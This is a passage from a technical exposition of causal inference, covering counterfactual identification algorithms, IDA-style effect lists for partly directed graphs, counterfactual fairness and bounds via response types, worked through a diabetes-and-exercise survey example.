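The smoking example gives a query that passes. Smoking (X) causes cancer (Y) only through tar (M), and a hidden genotype affects both smoking and cancer. What would the cancer risk of non-smokers be if they had smoked? The counterfactual graph contains X, M(1) and Y(1), and its components are {M(1)} and {X, Y(1)}. Although X is 0 in the real world and 1 in the hypothetical one, this causes no conflict in the second component, because the only direct cause of cancer is tar. So

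P(Y(1)=1, X=0) = Σ_m P(m | do(X=1)) P(Y=1, X=0 | do(m)).

We can compute both factors from the survey data, as in the front-door derivation. Dividing by P(X=0) gives

P(Y(1)=1 | X=0) = Σ_m P(m | X=1) P(Y=1 | m, X=0) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The actual risk for non-smokers is 0.26, so smoking would have raised it by 0.18.

IDC* handles conditional queries in general. It first turns as many observations as possible into interventions, using rule 2 of the do-calculus on the counterfactual graph. It then runs ID* and divides. Shpitser and Pearl's own example involves three worlds. A patient has taken dose x′ of one drug and dose d of another, and we know how an intermediate symptom Z responds to dose d. We want the probability of a symptom Y if the patient had taken dose x of the first drug instead. That drug works only through W, as smoking works only through tar, and the answer is

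Σ_w P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) P(w | do(x)) / P(x′).

ID* fails when asked, for the diabetes survey, what share of the people who do not exercise and have diabetes would have avoided it by exercising. Y and Y(1) share the draw U_Y, so they belong to the same component. Exercise is a direct cause of both, but its value is 0 for Y and 1 for Y(1). These different values are the conflict in step 4 that makes ID* fail.

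The two coin models show why no other method could do better. For larger graphs, Shpitser and Pearl adapt the pair of models they used for hedges. Two of the variables depend on X in one model but not in the other. Within any single world, the two influences of X cancel, so no experiment can distinguish the models. When a query takes one of the two variables from a world with X = 1 and the other from a world with X = 0, the influences no longer cancel. The probability that a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome cannot be determined from experiments for the same reason.

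Shpitser and Pearl prove both algorithms complete, but the test in step 4 ignores how many values a variable can take. Suppose a hidden attitude affects both exercise and diabetes. ID* then fails on P(Y(1)=1, X=0), because exercise is set to 1 and observed to be 0 in the same component. Yet with only two levels of exercise,

P(Y(1)=1) = P(Y=1, X=1) + P(Y(1)=1, X=0).

A trial gives the left side and a survey gives the first term on the right, so we can find the last term by subtraction. Shpitser and Pearl note that this works for any graph when the treatment has two values. With three or more, the equation has several unknowns, and we also need information from the graph.

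### Nested counterfactuals and a limited set of experiments

Some questions put one hypothetical world inside another. Suppose exercise affects weight, and we want to know how much it protects against diabetes by other routes. We compare a world where nobody exercises with one where everyone exercises but keeps the weight they would have had without exercise. If Y is diabetes and Z is weight, the outcome in the second world is Y(1, Z(0)). The difference in outcomes between the two worlds is the natural direct effect.

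Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that we can always remove the nesting by summing over the values of the inner variable:

P(Y(1, Z(0)) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(1, z) = y, Z(0) = z).

If we read weight as a mediator in the survey, no hidden cause links weight and diabetes, so the right side becomes Σ_z P(y | X=1, z) P(z | X=0). This gives a diabetes risk of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34, compared with 0.44 if nobody exercised. The natural direct effect is therefore −0.10, and the rest of the total effect comes through weight.

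Correa and colleagues also drop the assumption that we have the results of every experiment. Their algorithm, CTFID, takes a list of the experiments we do have. It adds the ancestors of the variables in the query, rewrites each variable as a response to its direct causes, and splits the result into components. A component with conflicting values fails, as in ID*. For each of the others, CTFID checks whether the available data determine its interventional probability.

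This can show that a small experiment is enough. Suppose a hidden attitude affects both exercise and weight but does not otherwise affect diabetes. The survey still gives the risk of diabetes for each combination of exercise and weight, but not the weights people would have if nobody exercised. A trial that assigned exercise and recorded weight would supply the missing weights without testing anyone for diabetes.

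A second version of the algorithm handles conditional queries, which sometimes have an answer when the corresponding joint probability does not. Tikka (2022), in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid*, gives a hiring example. Education (X) affects work experience (Z), and both affect whether an applicant is hired (Y). We want the chance that an applicant with education x′ would have been hired with education x, given that their experience would then have been z. The answer is

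P(Y(x)=y | Z(x)=z, X=x′) = P(y | x, z).

The probability of the evidence, P(Z(x)=z, X=x′), appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so we don't need to know it. Correa and colleagues give a similar case in which a hidden common cause makes the probability of the evidence impossible to find.

### The counterfactual calculus

The do-calculus has no way to write a question such as how people who exercise would have fared without it. Correa and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, provide a calculus that can. It has three rules:

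- **Rule 1, consistency:** P(Y(x)=y, X=x) = P(Y=y, X=x). Setting X to x makes no difference to people who have that value anyway.
- **Rule 2, independence:** P(Y(r)=y | X(t)=x, w) = P(Y(r)=y | w) if w d-separates Y(r) from X(t) in a graph of the worlds involved. Here r and t are any interventions, and w is a set of observations from any of the worlds.
- **Rule 3, exclusion:** P(Y(x, z)=y, w) = P(Y(z)=y, w) if no directed path leads from X to Y after we delete the arrows into Z.

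Rule 1 also holds inside another intervention and alongside other counterfactual events. Applying it requires no information from the graph, because it follows from the meaning of an intervention.

For rule 2, Correa and Bareinboim use a new graph, the ancestral multi-world network. It contains only the counterfactual variables in question and their ancestors, with duplicates already merged. Building it takes time proportional to the number of worlds times the size of the causal graph, while some earlier methods could require exponentially many graphs.

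The calculus gives a short derivation of the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the effect on people who actually received the treatment. Suppose weight affects exercise. The risk that people who exercise would have had without exercise is:

1. P(Y(0)=1 | X=1) = Σ_z P(Y(0)=1 | X=1, z) P(z | X=1), by ordinary probability.
2. This equals Σ_z P(Y(0)=1 | X=0, z) P(z | X=1), by rule 2, used once to drop X=1 and once to add X=0. Weight is the only link between X and Y(0), and we are conditioning on it.
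3. This equals Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=0, z) P(z | X=1), by rule 1.

Only 20 per cent of people who exercise are overweight, so their risk if they had not exercised would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. Their actual risk is 0.16, so the effect of treatment on the treated is 0.16 − 0.26 = −0.10.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that the calculus is complete. If a given set of observational and experimental distributions identifies a counterfactual in a known graph, these rules and ordinary probability steps are enough to derive it. Every do-calculus derivation also has an equivalent in the new calculus.

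### What an experiment can sample directly

An ordinary trial overrides people's own choices, so it does not show how those who would have exercised anyway fare without exercise. We could instead record whether people plan to exercise and then assign exercise at random. If the stated plans match what people would have done, the outcomes of those who planned to exercise but were assigned not to are samples from P(Y(0) | X=1).

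This is a simple form of counterfactual randomisation. In general, the experimenter changes the value of X that some of its effects receive, while leaving the natural value of X and its other effects alone. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, illustrate it with an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. An auditor wants to know whether a car's colour directly affects the decision. Colour may also affect the car's speed, through the reactions of other road users. Obstacles missing from the data may affect both speed and the decision.

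Because of the obstacles, ordinary experiments do not identify the natural direct effect of colour. But the auditor can edit the footage to show colour x while keeping the speed the car had with its real colour, x′. The system's decision on the edited footage is a sample of Y(x, Z(x′)) among cars of colour x′. In this example, nothing hidden affects colour along with speed or the decision, so the result holds for all cars.

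Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter could draw samples from it through some sequence of permitted actions. If X has two separate effects, Y and Z, an experimenter could in principle send a different value of X to each, which would make the joint distribution of Y(x), Z(x′) and the natural value of X realizable. If X affects both only through a third variable A, that distribution is not realizable, because A would need to take two values at once. The joint distribution of a person's outcomes with and without exercise is not realizable either.

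Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm, CTFIDU+, is complete for any collection of realizable data on a known graph. They also prove that data from these richer experiments cannot identify any counterfactual outside the realizable set, provided that the functions in the model may take any form. So even the most flexible experiments could not determine what share of people with diabetes would have avoided it by exercising, although their data can narrow the range of possible answers.

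### When some edges have no direction

All of these methods start from a known graph. The survey leaves the edge X—Z undirected, and the effect of treatment on the treated depends on that edge's direction.

| | If weight affects exercise (Z→X) | If exercise affects weight (X→Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk for people who exercise | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Their risk if they had not exercised | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 |
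| Effect of treatment on the treated | −0.10 | −0.28 |

In the second column, no measured variable causes exercise. If the people who exercise had not done so, they would therefore have had the same risk as everyone else, and 80 per cent of them would have been overweight.

Both effects equal the total effects found earlier, but this is a feature of the table, in which exercise lowers the risk by the same amount at every weight. The two kinds of effect can differ. What does hold in general, for a treatment with two values, is that the equation

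P(Y(0)=1) = P(Y=1, X=0) + P(Y(0)=1 | X=1) P(X=1)

contains only two quantities that the data do not supply directly. One is the risk if nobody exercised, and the other is the risk that people who exercise would have had without it. Each determines the other, in every graph and whether or not there are hidden common causes. It follows that Perković's criterion for MPDAGs and the IDP algorithm for PAGs also settle this counterfactual question for a single yes-or-no treatment.

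When the treatment has more than two levels, Perković's criterion is still sufficient for a single treatment and outcome in an MPDAG. If the outcome is not a parent of the treatment, the treatment's known parents block every back-door path. We can then use the formula derived above, with those parents in place of weight.

For other counterfactuals, we can run a complete algorithm such as CTFID on each DAG that the graph allows. The query is identified if the algorithm succeeds on every DAG and the formulas agree, and it is not identified if the algorithm fails on any DAG. One undirected edge requires two runs, but with more undirected edges there are soon too many DAGs to check.

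Different formulas may also give the same number. The natural direct effect of exercise is −0.10 in both readings of the survey. If weight affects exercise, exercise does not change people's weight, and the direct effect compares risks of 0.25 and 0.35. If exercise affects weight, the risks are 0.34 and 0.44. The match again depends on exercise lowering the risk equally at every weight, so the two readings could give different direct effects with a different table.

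### Fair predictions from a partly directed graph

One line of research on counterfactual fairness avoids calculating counterfactual probabilities by looking for variables that an action cannot change. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same if a sensitive attribute, such as the person's sex, had been different. Kusner and colleagues showed in 2017 that a prediction is fair in this sense if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect.

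In a DAG, these variables are easy to find. For MPDAGs, *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the variables into definite descendants, definite non-descendants and possible descendants of the attribute A. A variable T is a definite non-descendant of A if no possibly causal path leads from A to T.

To recognise a definite descendant, we look at the possibly causal paths from A to T that have no shortcuts, meaning no edges between variables that are not next to each other on the path. We collect the first variable after A on each path. T is a definite descendant of A in exactly two cases:

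- A has a known arrow into one of the collected variables.
- At least two of the collected variables are not adjacent to each other.

The second case works even if every edge at A is undirected. Suppose the graph contains A—B and A—C, and B and C are not adjacent. If both edges pointed into A, they would create a new unshielded collider. So at least one must point out of A, and the path that starts with that edge leads to T. We therefore know that A affects T, but not which route the effect takes.

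In the survey example, suppose an insurer wants to predict diabetes without letting exercise influence the prediction. Family history is a definite non-descendant of exercise, so it is safe to use. Weight is only a possible descendant, so it is safe if it affects exercise but not if exercise affects it.

Zuo and colleagues show that this uncertainty disappears if we know that the sensitive attribute has no causes in the graph. Every other variable is then either a definite descendant, which a path of arrows reaches from the attribute, or a definite non-descendant. This assumption is reasonable for sex, which education and salary cannot affect, but it would be hard to defend for exercise.

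Without such knowledge, being cautious about which variables to use makes predictions less accurate. Zuo and colleagues simulated 100 random graphs with 10 variables each and measured how much each prediction changed when the attribute changed. Predictions that used only definite non-descendants of the attribute did not change, and their average error was 1.14. Adding the possible descendants reduced the error to 1.03 and produced an average change of 0.02. Using every variable reduced the error to 0.62 but increased the change to 0.29.

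Zuo and colleagues also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 students, treating sex as having no causes. In the graph they learned, sex had four descendants: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Leaving sex and these four variables out of the prediction raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51. The result depends on the learned graph being correct and on there being no hidden common causes. They leave PAGs to future work.

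As of late 2026, there appears to be no complete criterion for counterfactual questions in general over CPDAGs, MPDAGs or PAGs, though the evidence is indirect. In March 2026, Raghavan and Bareinboim compared the main algorithms for counterfactual identification, and every complete one takes a single known causal graph as input. A researcher with a partly directed graph has to rely on special cases, such as the effect of a yes-or-no treatment on the treated, or test the candidate DAGs one at a time.

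### Assumptions that settle every counterfactual

Restricting the functions in the model can also provide answers. Shpitser and Pearl point out that experiments identify every counterfactual if all the functions are linear. Chen and Du (2025) ask in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* which weaker assumptions would give the same result.

Their central idea is that two models can label their background variables differently and still be equivalent. For example, one model might describe people's unmeasured luck on a scale from 0 to 1 and another on a scale from 0 to 100. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and we can convert each background variable in one into its counterpart in the other, one to one, so that:

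- the converted background variables have the distribution that the second model gives them;
- each function produces the same output as its counterpart, whatever the values of the other variables.

Chen and Du prove that such models agree on every counterfactual.

They then give conditions under which all the models that fit the data are exogenously isomorphic. We must know the causal order and the distribution of the data, which must have a positive density everywhere, and there must be no hidden common causes. Each function must also be strictly monotonic in its background variable, always increasing or always decreasing, whatever the values of the direct causes. (For variables that consist of several numbers, a similar condition applies to each number in turn.)

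This kind of monotonicity determines the counterfactuals because it preserves ranks. If a patient's health is at the 10th percentile among people who took the same dose, it would also have been at the 10th percentile at any other dose. We can therefore find the patient's rank from the data and look up the outcome at that rank among people who took the other dose.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, objects that this is a choice that no experiment can check. In De Lara's example, a randomised trial assigns doses between 0 and 10. Health at dose t is normally distributed with variance 1 around an average of m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), which is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4, and her health was 5. What would it have been at dose 6? Here are two models that both fit the trial exactly:

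- Y = m(T) + U. Alice was 2.8 below average at dose 4 and would also have been 2.8 below average at dose 6, so her health would have been about 6.9.
- Y = m(T) + U for doses below 5, and Y = m(T) − U for doses above 5. Alice would have been 2.8 above average at dose 6, so her health would have been about 12.6.

A third model makes the outcomes at the two doses imperfectly correlated and gives a range of values centred on about 8.0. De Lara calls the choice among such models "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". Many researchers make this choice without noticing, because the common practice of adding a noise term to an equation, as in the first model, assumes that ranks stay the same. De Lara proposes that analysts first fit the part of the model that data can test, then state separately how they assume each person's outcomes under different treatments are related.

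The objection also applies to Chen and Du's theorem. Given a causal order, no hidden common causes and continuous data of the kind they assume, we can always build a monotonic model that fits the data by giving each person a rank and generating the outcomes from the ranks. The data can therefore never count against monotonicity. The theorem is correct, but its single answer comes partly from assuming monotonicity. That may be acceptable if we have another reason to think that ranks persist, such as knowledge of how a drug works.

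The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals altogether because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only a counterfactual analysis can show which counterfactual questions experiments can answer and which extra assumptions the rest would need. Their reply is convincing for questions such as the effect of treatment on the treated. In Alice's case, the analysis identifies the assumption we need but provides no evidence for it.

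Assumptions about mechanisms do not always help orient undirected edges either. Chen and Du's theorem, for example, takes the causal order as given. If the survey had recorded hours of exercise, body weight and blood sugar as continuous measurements, the theorem would give one full set of counterfactual answers with weight before exercise and another with exercise before weight.

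## Listing the effects that the candidate graphs allow

If missing arrow directions are the only reason an effect is not identified, we can still list every value it might have. Each DAG that the graph allows implies one effect, so the list is finite. The list contains the true effect if the true DAG is one of those the graph allows. For the effect of exercise in the survey, the list is {−0.10, −0.28}.

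### The IDA method

The standard way to produce such a list is IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) developed it in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* to find genes that affect how much riboflavin (vitamin B2) a bacterium produces. They had measurements of 4,088 genes in only 71 samples, and no experimental data.

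In a DAG without hidden common causes, adjusting for the treatment's parents always gives the right effect, unless the outcome is one of those parents, in which case the effect is zero. So we don't need the whole DAG, only the treatment's parents. IDA tries each possibility in turn:

1. Learn a CPDAG from the data.
2. Find the variables joined to the treatment by undirected edges. Any selection of them, together with the known parents, is a candidate parent set.
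3. Discard the candidates that don't occur in any DAG of the class.
4. For each remaining candidate, estimate the effect by adjusting for it. In a linear model, this means regressing the outcome on the treatment and the candidate parents, and taking the treatment's coefficient. If the outcome is among the candidate parents, record a zero.
5. Collect the results.

Maathuis and colleagues prove that Step 3 can be done by checking only the treatment and its neighbours, without listing all the DAGs. A candidate set occurs in some DAG of the class exactly when directing its edges into the treatment, and the treatment's other undirected edges outward, creates no new unshielded collider at the treatment.

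In their example, the undirected edges form the chain X₃—X₂—X₁—X₄, and X₁ is the treatment. The candidate parent sets are the empty set, {X₂}, {X₄} and {X₂, X₄}. The set {X₂, X₄} is ruled out because X₂ and X₄ are not adjacent and would form a new unshielded collider at X₁. The class contains four DAGs, but two of them have {X₂} as the parent set. IDA therefore needs three regressions, one for each valid parent set, instead of one for each DAG, and it finds the same distinct values.

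The time saved grows quickly with the size of the graph. With nine possible causes, the version that builds every DAG took an average of 17.6 seconds on the computers of the time, and the local version took 0.09. With 99 possible causes, the local version took 2.8 seconds. It can still be slow if many undirected edges meet at the treatment, because each one doubles the number of candidates to check.

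The local check can fail once we add known directions to a CPDAG. Suppose the survey had left out family history, so that undirected edges joined each pair of exercise, weight and diabetes, and we then learned that weight affects diabetes. Making diabetes the only parent of exercise would pass the check but create a cycle, because exercise would affect weight, which affects diabetes, which would affect exercise. Semi-local versions of IDA avoid such cycles by applying Meek's orientation rules to each candidate. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022) describes further variants for different kinds of background knowledge, such as knowing that one variable does not cause another.

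### Several treatments at once

*Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extended IDA to interventions on several variables at once, such as deleting two genes. The method, joint-IDA, must consider combinations of parent sets, one set per treatment, that can occur in the same DAG.

A single regression may not be enough here, because one treatment may affect another. In a linear model where X₁ may affect X₂ but not the reverse, the effect of X₁ on Y when we also set X₂ is

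(effect of X₁ on Y) − (effect of X₁ on X₂) × (effect of X₂ on Y).

Each term is the total effect of a single treatment, so the parents of X₁ and X₂ are still all we need to know.

### Directing as few edges as possible

IDA can estimate the same effect more than once because it orients every undirected edge at the treatment, including edges whose direction doesn't change the effect. In Guo and Perković's example with seven DAGs but only three distinct effects, A is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and V₁ and V₂ are other variables. The graph contains A→Y, and its undirected edges are A—V₁, A—V₂, V₁—V₂ and V₁—Y.

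Across the seven DAGs, A has four different parent sets. For numbers, we can use a linear model that Guo and Perković simulated on a graph with the same adjacencies:

- V₁ = A + noise
- V₂ = A + 2V₁ + noise
- Y = 2A + V₁ + noise

| Parents of A | Number of DAGs | Effect of A on Y in the population | Estimate from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| V₂ | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| V₁ | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
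| V₁ and V₂ | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The last two rows give the same effect. When V₁ is a parent of A, A and V₁ together separate V₂ from Y, so adjusting for V₂ as well does not change the effect in the population, although it does change the estimate from a finite sample.

Someone who sees only the estimates 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.9 would count four possible effects, but 2.1 and 2.2 estimate the same one. More data would close the gap between those two but not the gap between 1.9 and 2.1, and the output doesn't show which gap would close. The duplicate may also lead a researcher to waste effort on finding the direction of A—V₂, which would not help to determine the effect if V₁ affects A.

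Guo and Perković's algorithm, IDGraphs, avoids duplicates by directing edges only when it has to:

1. If the graph identifies the effect, keep the graph and stop.
2. Otherwise, find a shortest proper possibly causal path from the treatment to the outcome that starts with an undirected edge.
3. Make two copies of the graph, with that first edge directed one way in each, and apply Meek's rules to both.
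4. Repeat the procedure on each copy.

In the example, the shortest such path is A—V₁—Y, so the algorithm starts with A—V₁. If V₁→A, the longer path A—V₂—V₁—Y is no longer possibly causal, because an arrow points back from V₁ to A. The effect is then identified, and A—V₂ can stay undirected. If A→V₁, the longer path remains possibly causal, and the algorithm has to direct A—V₂ too. The algorithm produces three graphs, one for each distinct effect. It would have produced four if it had started with A—V₂.

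The order matters because the first edge of a shortest path needs a direction in any case. Guo and Perković prove that each DAG belongs to exactly one of the final graphs, and that any two final graphs imply different effects for at least one distribution. The effects from two graphs may still be equal in a particular population.

Guo and Perković compared the methods on about 55,000 random problems with 500 cases each. Local IDA often returned more distinct values than there were possible effects, especially when few effects were possible. Optimal IDA, a version that picks the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimate, returned the right number of distinct values for single treatments.

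Joint-IDA produced many more duplicates. For the joint effect of A and V₁ in the linear model above, with the direction of A—Y also unknown, there are four possible pairs of effects, but joint-IDA returned seven. Optimal IDA returned only two, because no adjustment set exists for some graphs. IDGraphs took about twice as long as the IDA methods, which seems acceptable for a list with the right number of entries.

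*Estimate Collapsibility of Causal Effects in Completed Partial DAGs* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of IDA that first removes variables not needed for the estimate and then lists the effects in the smaller graph. On random graphs, it returned almost exactly the same values as IDA. For graphs with 100 variables, the ratio of IDA's running time to the new method's averaged about 18. In the densest of these graphs, however, the mean running time fell only from 1.77 to 1.08 seconds, so the largest gains must have been on problems that IDA already solved quickly.

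### How to use the list

The smallest absolute value in the list is a lower limit on the size of the effect. For exercise it is 0.10, so exercise changes the risk of diabetes by at least 10 percentage points whichever way the undirected edge points. If all the values have the same sign, we also know the direction of the effect. Both values for exercise are negative, so exercise lowers the risk. If the list contains zero, there may be no effect. A list such as {−0.5, 0.6} would imply a large effect in an unknown direction.

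Maathuis and colleagues ranked the riboflavin genes by this lower limit. To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated the analysis on ten resampled data sets and took the median for each gene. About 200 of the 4,088 genes stood out as promising targets for genetic modification. Only one of their top ten genes was also in the top ten from the Lasso, a regression method that keeps only the strongest predictors. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the method, and without experiments they could not tell which ranking was better.

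The estimated lower limit can be wrong if the graph is wrong. In one of the simulations by Maathuis and colleagues, the only possible effect was about 0.63, but for some of the 50 data sets IDA learned the wrong CPDAG and also listed zero, which made the estimated lower limit zero. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, warn that it is difficult to put accurate error bars on effects estimated from a learned graph.

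The learned graph may not represent any class of DAGs. For example, it may contain a square of undirected edges, which we can't direct without creating a cycle or a new unshielded collider. According to *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021), the IDA function in the R package pcalg rejects such a graph, and the user has to repair it by hand using subject knowledge. Learning algorithms can also return several equivalence classes when their assumptions fail (*Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, 2025). A cautious analyst would then combine the lists of effects from all the classes.

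A value that appears often in the list is not necessarily more probable, because the repetitions only count DAGs, and the data fit every DAG in the class equally well. To turn the counts into probabilities, we would have to assume that every DAG was equally likely to begin with. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) nevertheless suggests guessing that an effect is positive when its list contains 1 six times and −1 only once.

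That assumption has odd consequences. The survey's graph represents two DAGs, one for each possible effect of exercise. Suppose the survey also recorded clothing size, which is associated with the other variables only through weight. The graph would then have an undirected edge between clothing size and weight and represent three DAGs. Weight affects exercise in two of them, so the effect of −0.10 would appear twice and −0.28 once. If the survey had instead recorded spending on running shoes, associated with the other variables only through exercise, −0.28 would appear twice and −0.10 once. Neither variable is evidence about whether exercise affects weight.

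Local IDA counts parent sets rather than DAGs, so its counts have a different meaning. Wienöbst and colleagues describe an effect that holds in six of ten DAGs, but local IDA does not keep that proportion. Their fast counting method can recover such numbers, though the objection to reading them as probabilities still applies. For the same reason, the average of the listed effects is not a sensible estimate of the true effect.

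### The yeast test

The best-known test of IDA against real experiments is in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis et al., 2010). Maathuis and colleagues applied IDA to measurements of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples where no gene had been deleted. They ranked the predicted effects by their lower limits and compared them with the results of 234 experiments, each of which deleted a single gene. Each deletion could affect any of the other 5,360 genes, so there were about 1.25 million possible effects.

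They compared IDA with the Lasso, the elastic net (a related regression method), and random guessing. For a given number of false positives, IDA found more of the strongest measured effects than the others. This was encouraging evidence that a list of possible effects can help biologists decide which experiments to run first. *Causal statistical inference*, a later review, reproduces the comparison.

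Meinshausen and colleagues, who include one of IDA's inventors, later wrote that this result depends rather sensitively on how one defines a true positive. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a deletion has a strong effect on another gene only if both genes' activity falls outside the range seen in all the other samples. In a larger data set with 6,170 genes and 1,479 deletions, only about 0.1 per cent of possible effects met this definition.

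They did not test IDA on these data, but they tested the PC algorithm, which IDA normally uses to learn its graph. A newer method, invariant causal prediction, performed best. It looks for relationships that stay the same with and without interventions. Its top four predictions were all correct by the strict definition, as were seven of its top 20. Guessing 25 times at random would yield about 0.03 correct predictions on average. But unlike IDA in 2010, invariant causal prediction used data from other deletion experiments as well as from undisturbed samples.

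In *Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization*, Hill, Oates and colleagues (2016) included IDA in a test on the larger data set. They repeatedly drew 50 genes and tried to predict which affected which. Their own method, which learns from examples of known causes and non-causes, outperformed IDA at every sample size. They caution that the methods are not direct competitors, because IDA does not use those examples.

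Recent papers have not settled whether IDA predicts the effects of real interventions. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) uses the larger yeast data set to test another method based on invariance. Deng and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that their estimates agree with IDA's, but they use simulated data and so don't test either method against real interventions. The 2010 test therefore remains the main evidence that IDA works in the laboratory, and it covers only one organism and one way of scoring success.

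### If there may be hidden common causes

IDA assumes no hidden common causes. That may have been reasonable for the bacterium, since the data covered almost its whole genome, but it is doubtful for most surveys. In 2017 Malinsky and Spirtes published a variant, LV-IDA, that starts from a PAG and lists effects for the graphs the PAG represents.

Hidden common causes add many more candidate graphs and also make the list of effects incomplete. Guo and Perković point out that when a PAG does not identify an effect, at least one of its graphs does not identify it either, so no regression can estimate the effect for that graph. For example, if a hidden gene may affect both family history and diabetes, the effect of family history on diabetes could be anything from zero to +0.10. No finite list can cover all these values, so we need an interval.

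## Computing bounds when a question has no single answer

A missing arrow direction leaves a list of answers because the arrow can only point one way or the other. A hidden common cause leaves a whole range because its influence can have any strength. In the example where a hidden gene H determines family history, family history might raise the risk by some amount d, with the gene responsible for the rest of the 0.10:

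Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.15 − 0.1X + 0.3Z + dW + (0.1 − d)H

Every value of d produces the same table, because W and H are always equal. The effect can lie outside the range from 0 to 0.10 if the gene and family history have opposite effects.

Counterfactual questions have a range of possible answers for a similar reason. Among people who do not exercise and have diabetes, the share who would have avoided it by exercising was about 23 per cent in a model with one random draw per person and 62 per cent in a model with two. If some people follow the first model and the rest follow the second, the share can be anything in between.

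When a question has no single answer, we look for bounds, which are the lowest and highest answers that fit the data and our assumptions. The bounds are sharp, or tight, if no narrower interval would be valid.

### Bounds with no assumptions about hidden causes

Suppose we know only that diabetes does not affect exercise, and we allow hidden common causes of any kind. We want to know the risk of diabetes if everyone exercised. Half the population already exercises, and people who exercise and have diabetes make up 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the population. We cannot tell from the survey how many of the other half would have diabetes if they exercised. It could be none or all of them, so the risk is between 0.08 and 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58.

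The same reasoning gives bounds on the risk if nobody exercised. People who do not exercise and have diabetes make up 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.22 of the population, so the risk would be between 0.22 and 0.72. The effect of exercise is therefore between 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.64 and 0.58 − 0.22 = 0.36.

The general formula for each risk is

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, calls these the natural bounds and credits them to James Robins and Charles Manski, who published them in 1989 and 1990. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the interval for the effect is always 1 wide and includes zero. Without data, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1, so the survey halves the range but does not show whether exercise helps or harms.

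Taking weight and family history into account does not narrow the interval. If we calculated separate limits for each group, they would average to the same limits as before.

### Response types

We can reach the same answer by sorting people according to how their diabetes would respond to exercise. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, there are only four response types:

- "never": no diabetes with or without exercise
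- "always": diabetes with or without exercise
- "prevented": diabetes without exercise but not with it
- "caused": diabetes with exercise but not without it

Each person belongs to one of these four types, no matter how many hidden causes there are or how they work. We cannot see anyone's type, but the survey rules out two of the four for each person.

| Group in the survey | Share of population | Possible types |
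|---|---|---|
| Exercises, has diabetes | 0.08 | always, caused |
| Exercises, no diabetes | 0.42 | never, prevented |
| Doesn't exercise, has diabetes | 0.22 | always, prevented |
| Doesn't exercise, no diabetes | 0.28 | never, caused |

The total effect is the share of "caused" minus the share of "prevented". It is highest when we assign everyone we can to "caused", which gives 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.36, and lowest when we assign everyone we can to "prevented", which gives −(0.42 + 0.22) = −0.64.

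This is a small linear program, which means we maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of the four response types among people who exercise and among people who don't, eight in all. The shares cannot be negative, and those in each row of the table must add up to the observed share. Standard software solves such problems quickly and exactly, so we can bound queries that are too complicated to work out by hand.

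*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke 2013, first published with Judea Pearl in 1994) uses this approach to evaluate treatments in studies where people choose their own treatment, and to assess liability in product-safety cases. In a trial with imperfect compliance, for example, each person also has one of four response types for the treatment. They take it always, never, only if assigned to it, or only if not assigned to it. Combining these with the four response types for the outcome gives 16 groups, whose shares of the population are unknown. Random assignment narrows the bounds because these shares must be the same in both arms of the trial.

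In larger graphs the program may not be linear. Suppose exercise affects weight and weight affects diabetes, with no hidden common causes. Then how a person's weight responds to exercise is independent of how their diabetes responds to weight. The share of people with a given pair of response types is therefore the product of two unknown shares, which makes the program polynomial.

Guilherme Duarte and co-authors published a general method for computing such bounds in 2024. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) explains the method and uses it to choose experiments that narrow the bounds. The method replaces every hidden variable with a finite set of response types, which loses no generality when the measured variables are discrete. It then writes the query, the data and any assumptions as polynomials in the shares of those types. Minimizing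 and maximizing the query gives sharp bounds. If the solver stops early, it can still return valid bounds, but they may be wider than necessary.

The main difficulty is the number of response types. In the survey, diabetes has three yes-or-no causes, which can take eight combinations of values, so it has 2⁸ = 256 response types. With five such causes, it would have more than four billion.

### How often exercise makes the difference

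The share of "prevented" is the probability that a person would have diabetes without exercise but not with it. Pearl named this the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), because for these people exercise is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding diabetes.

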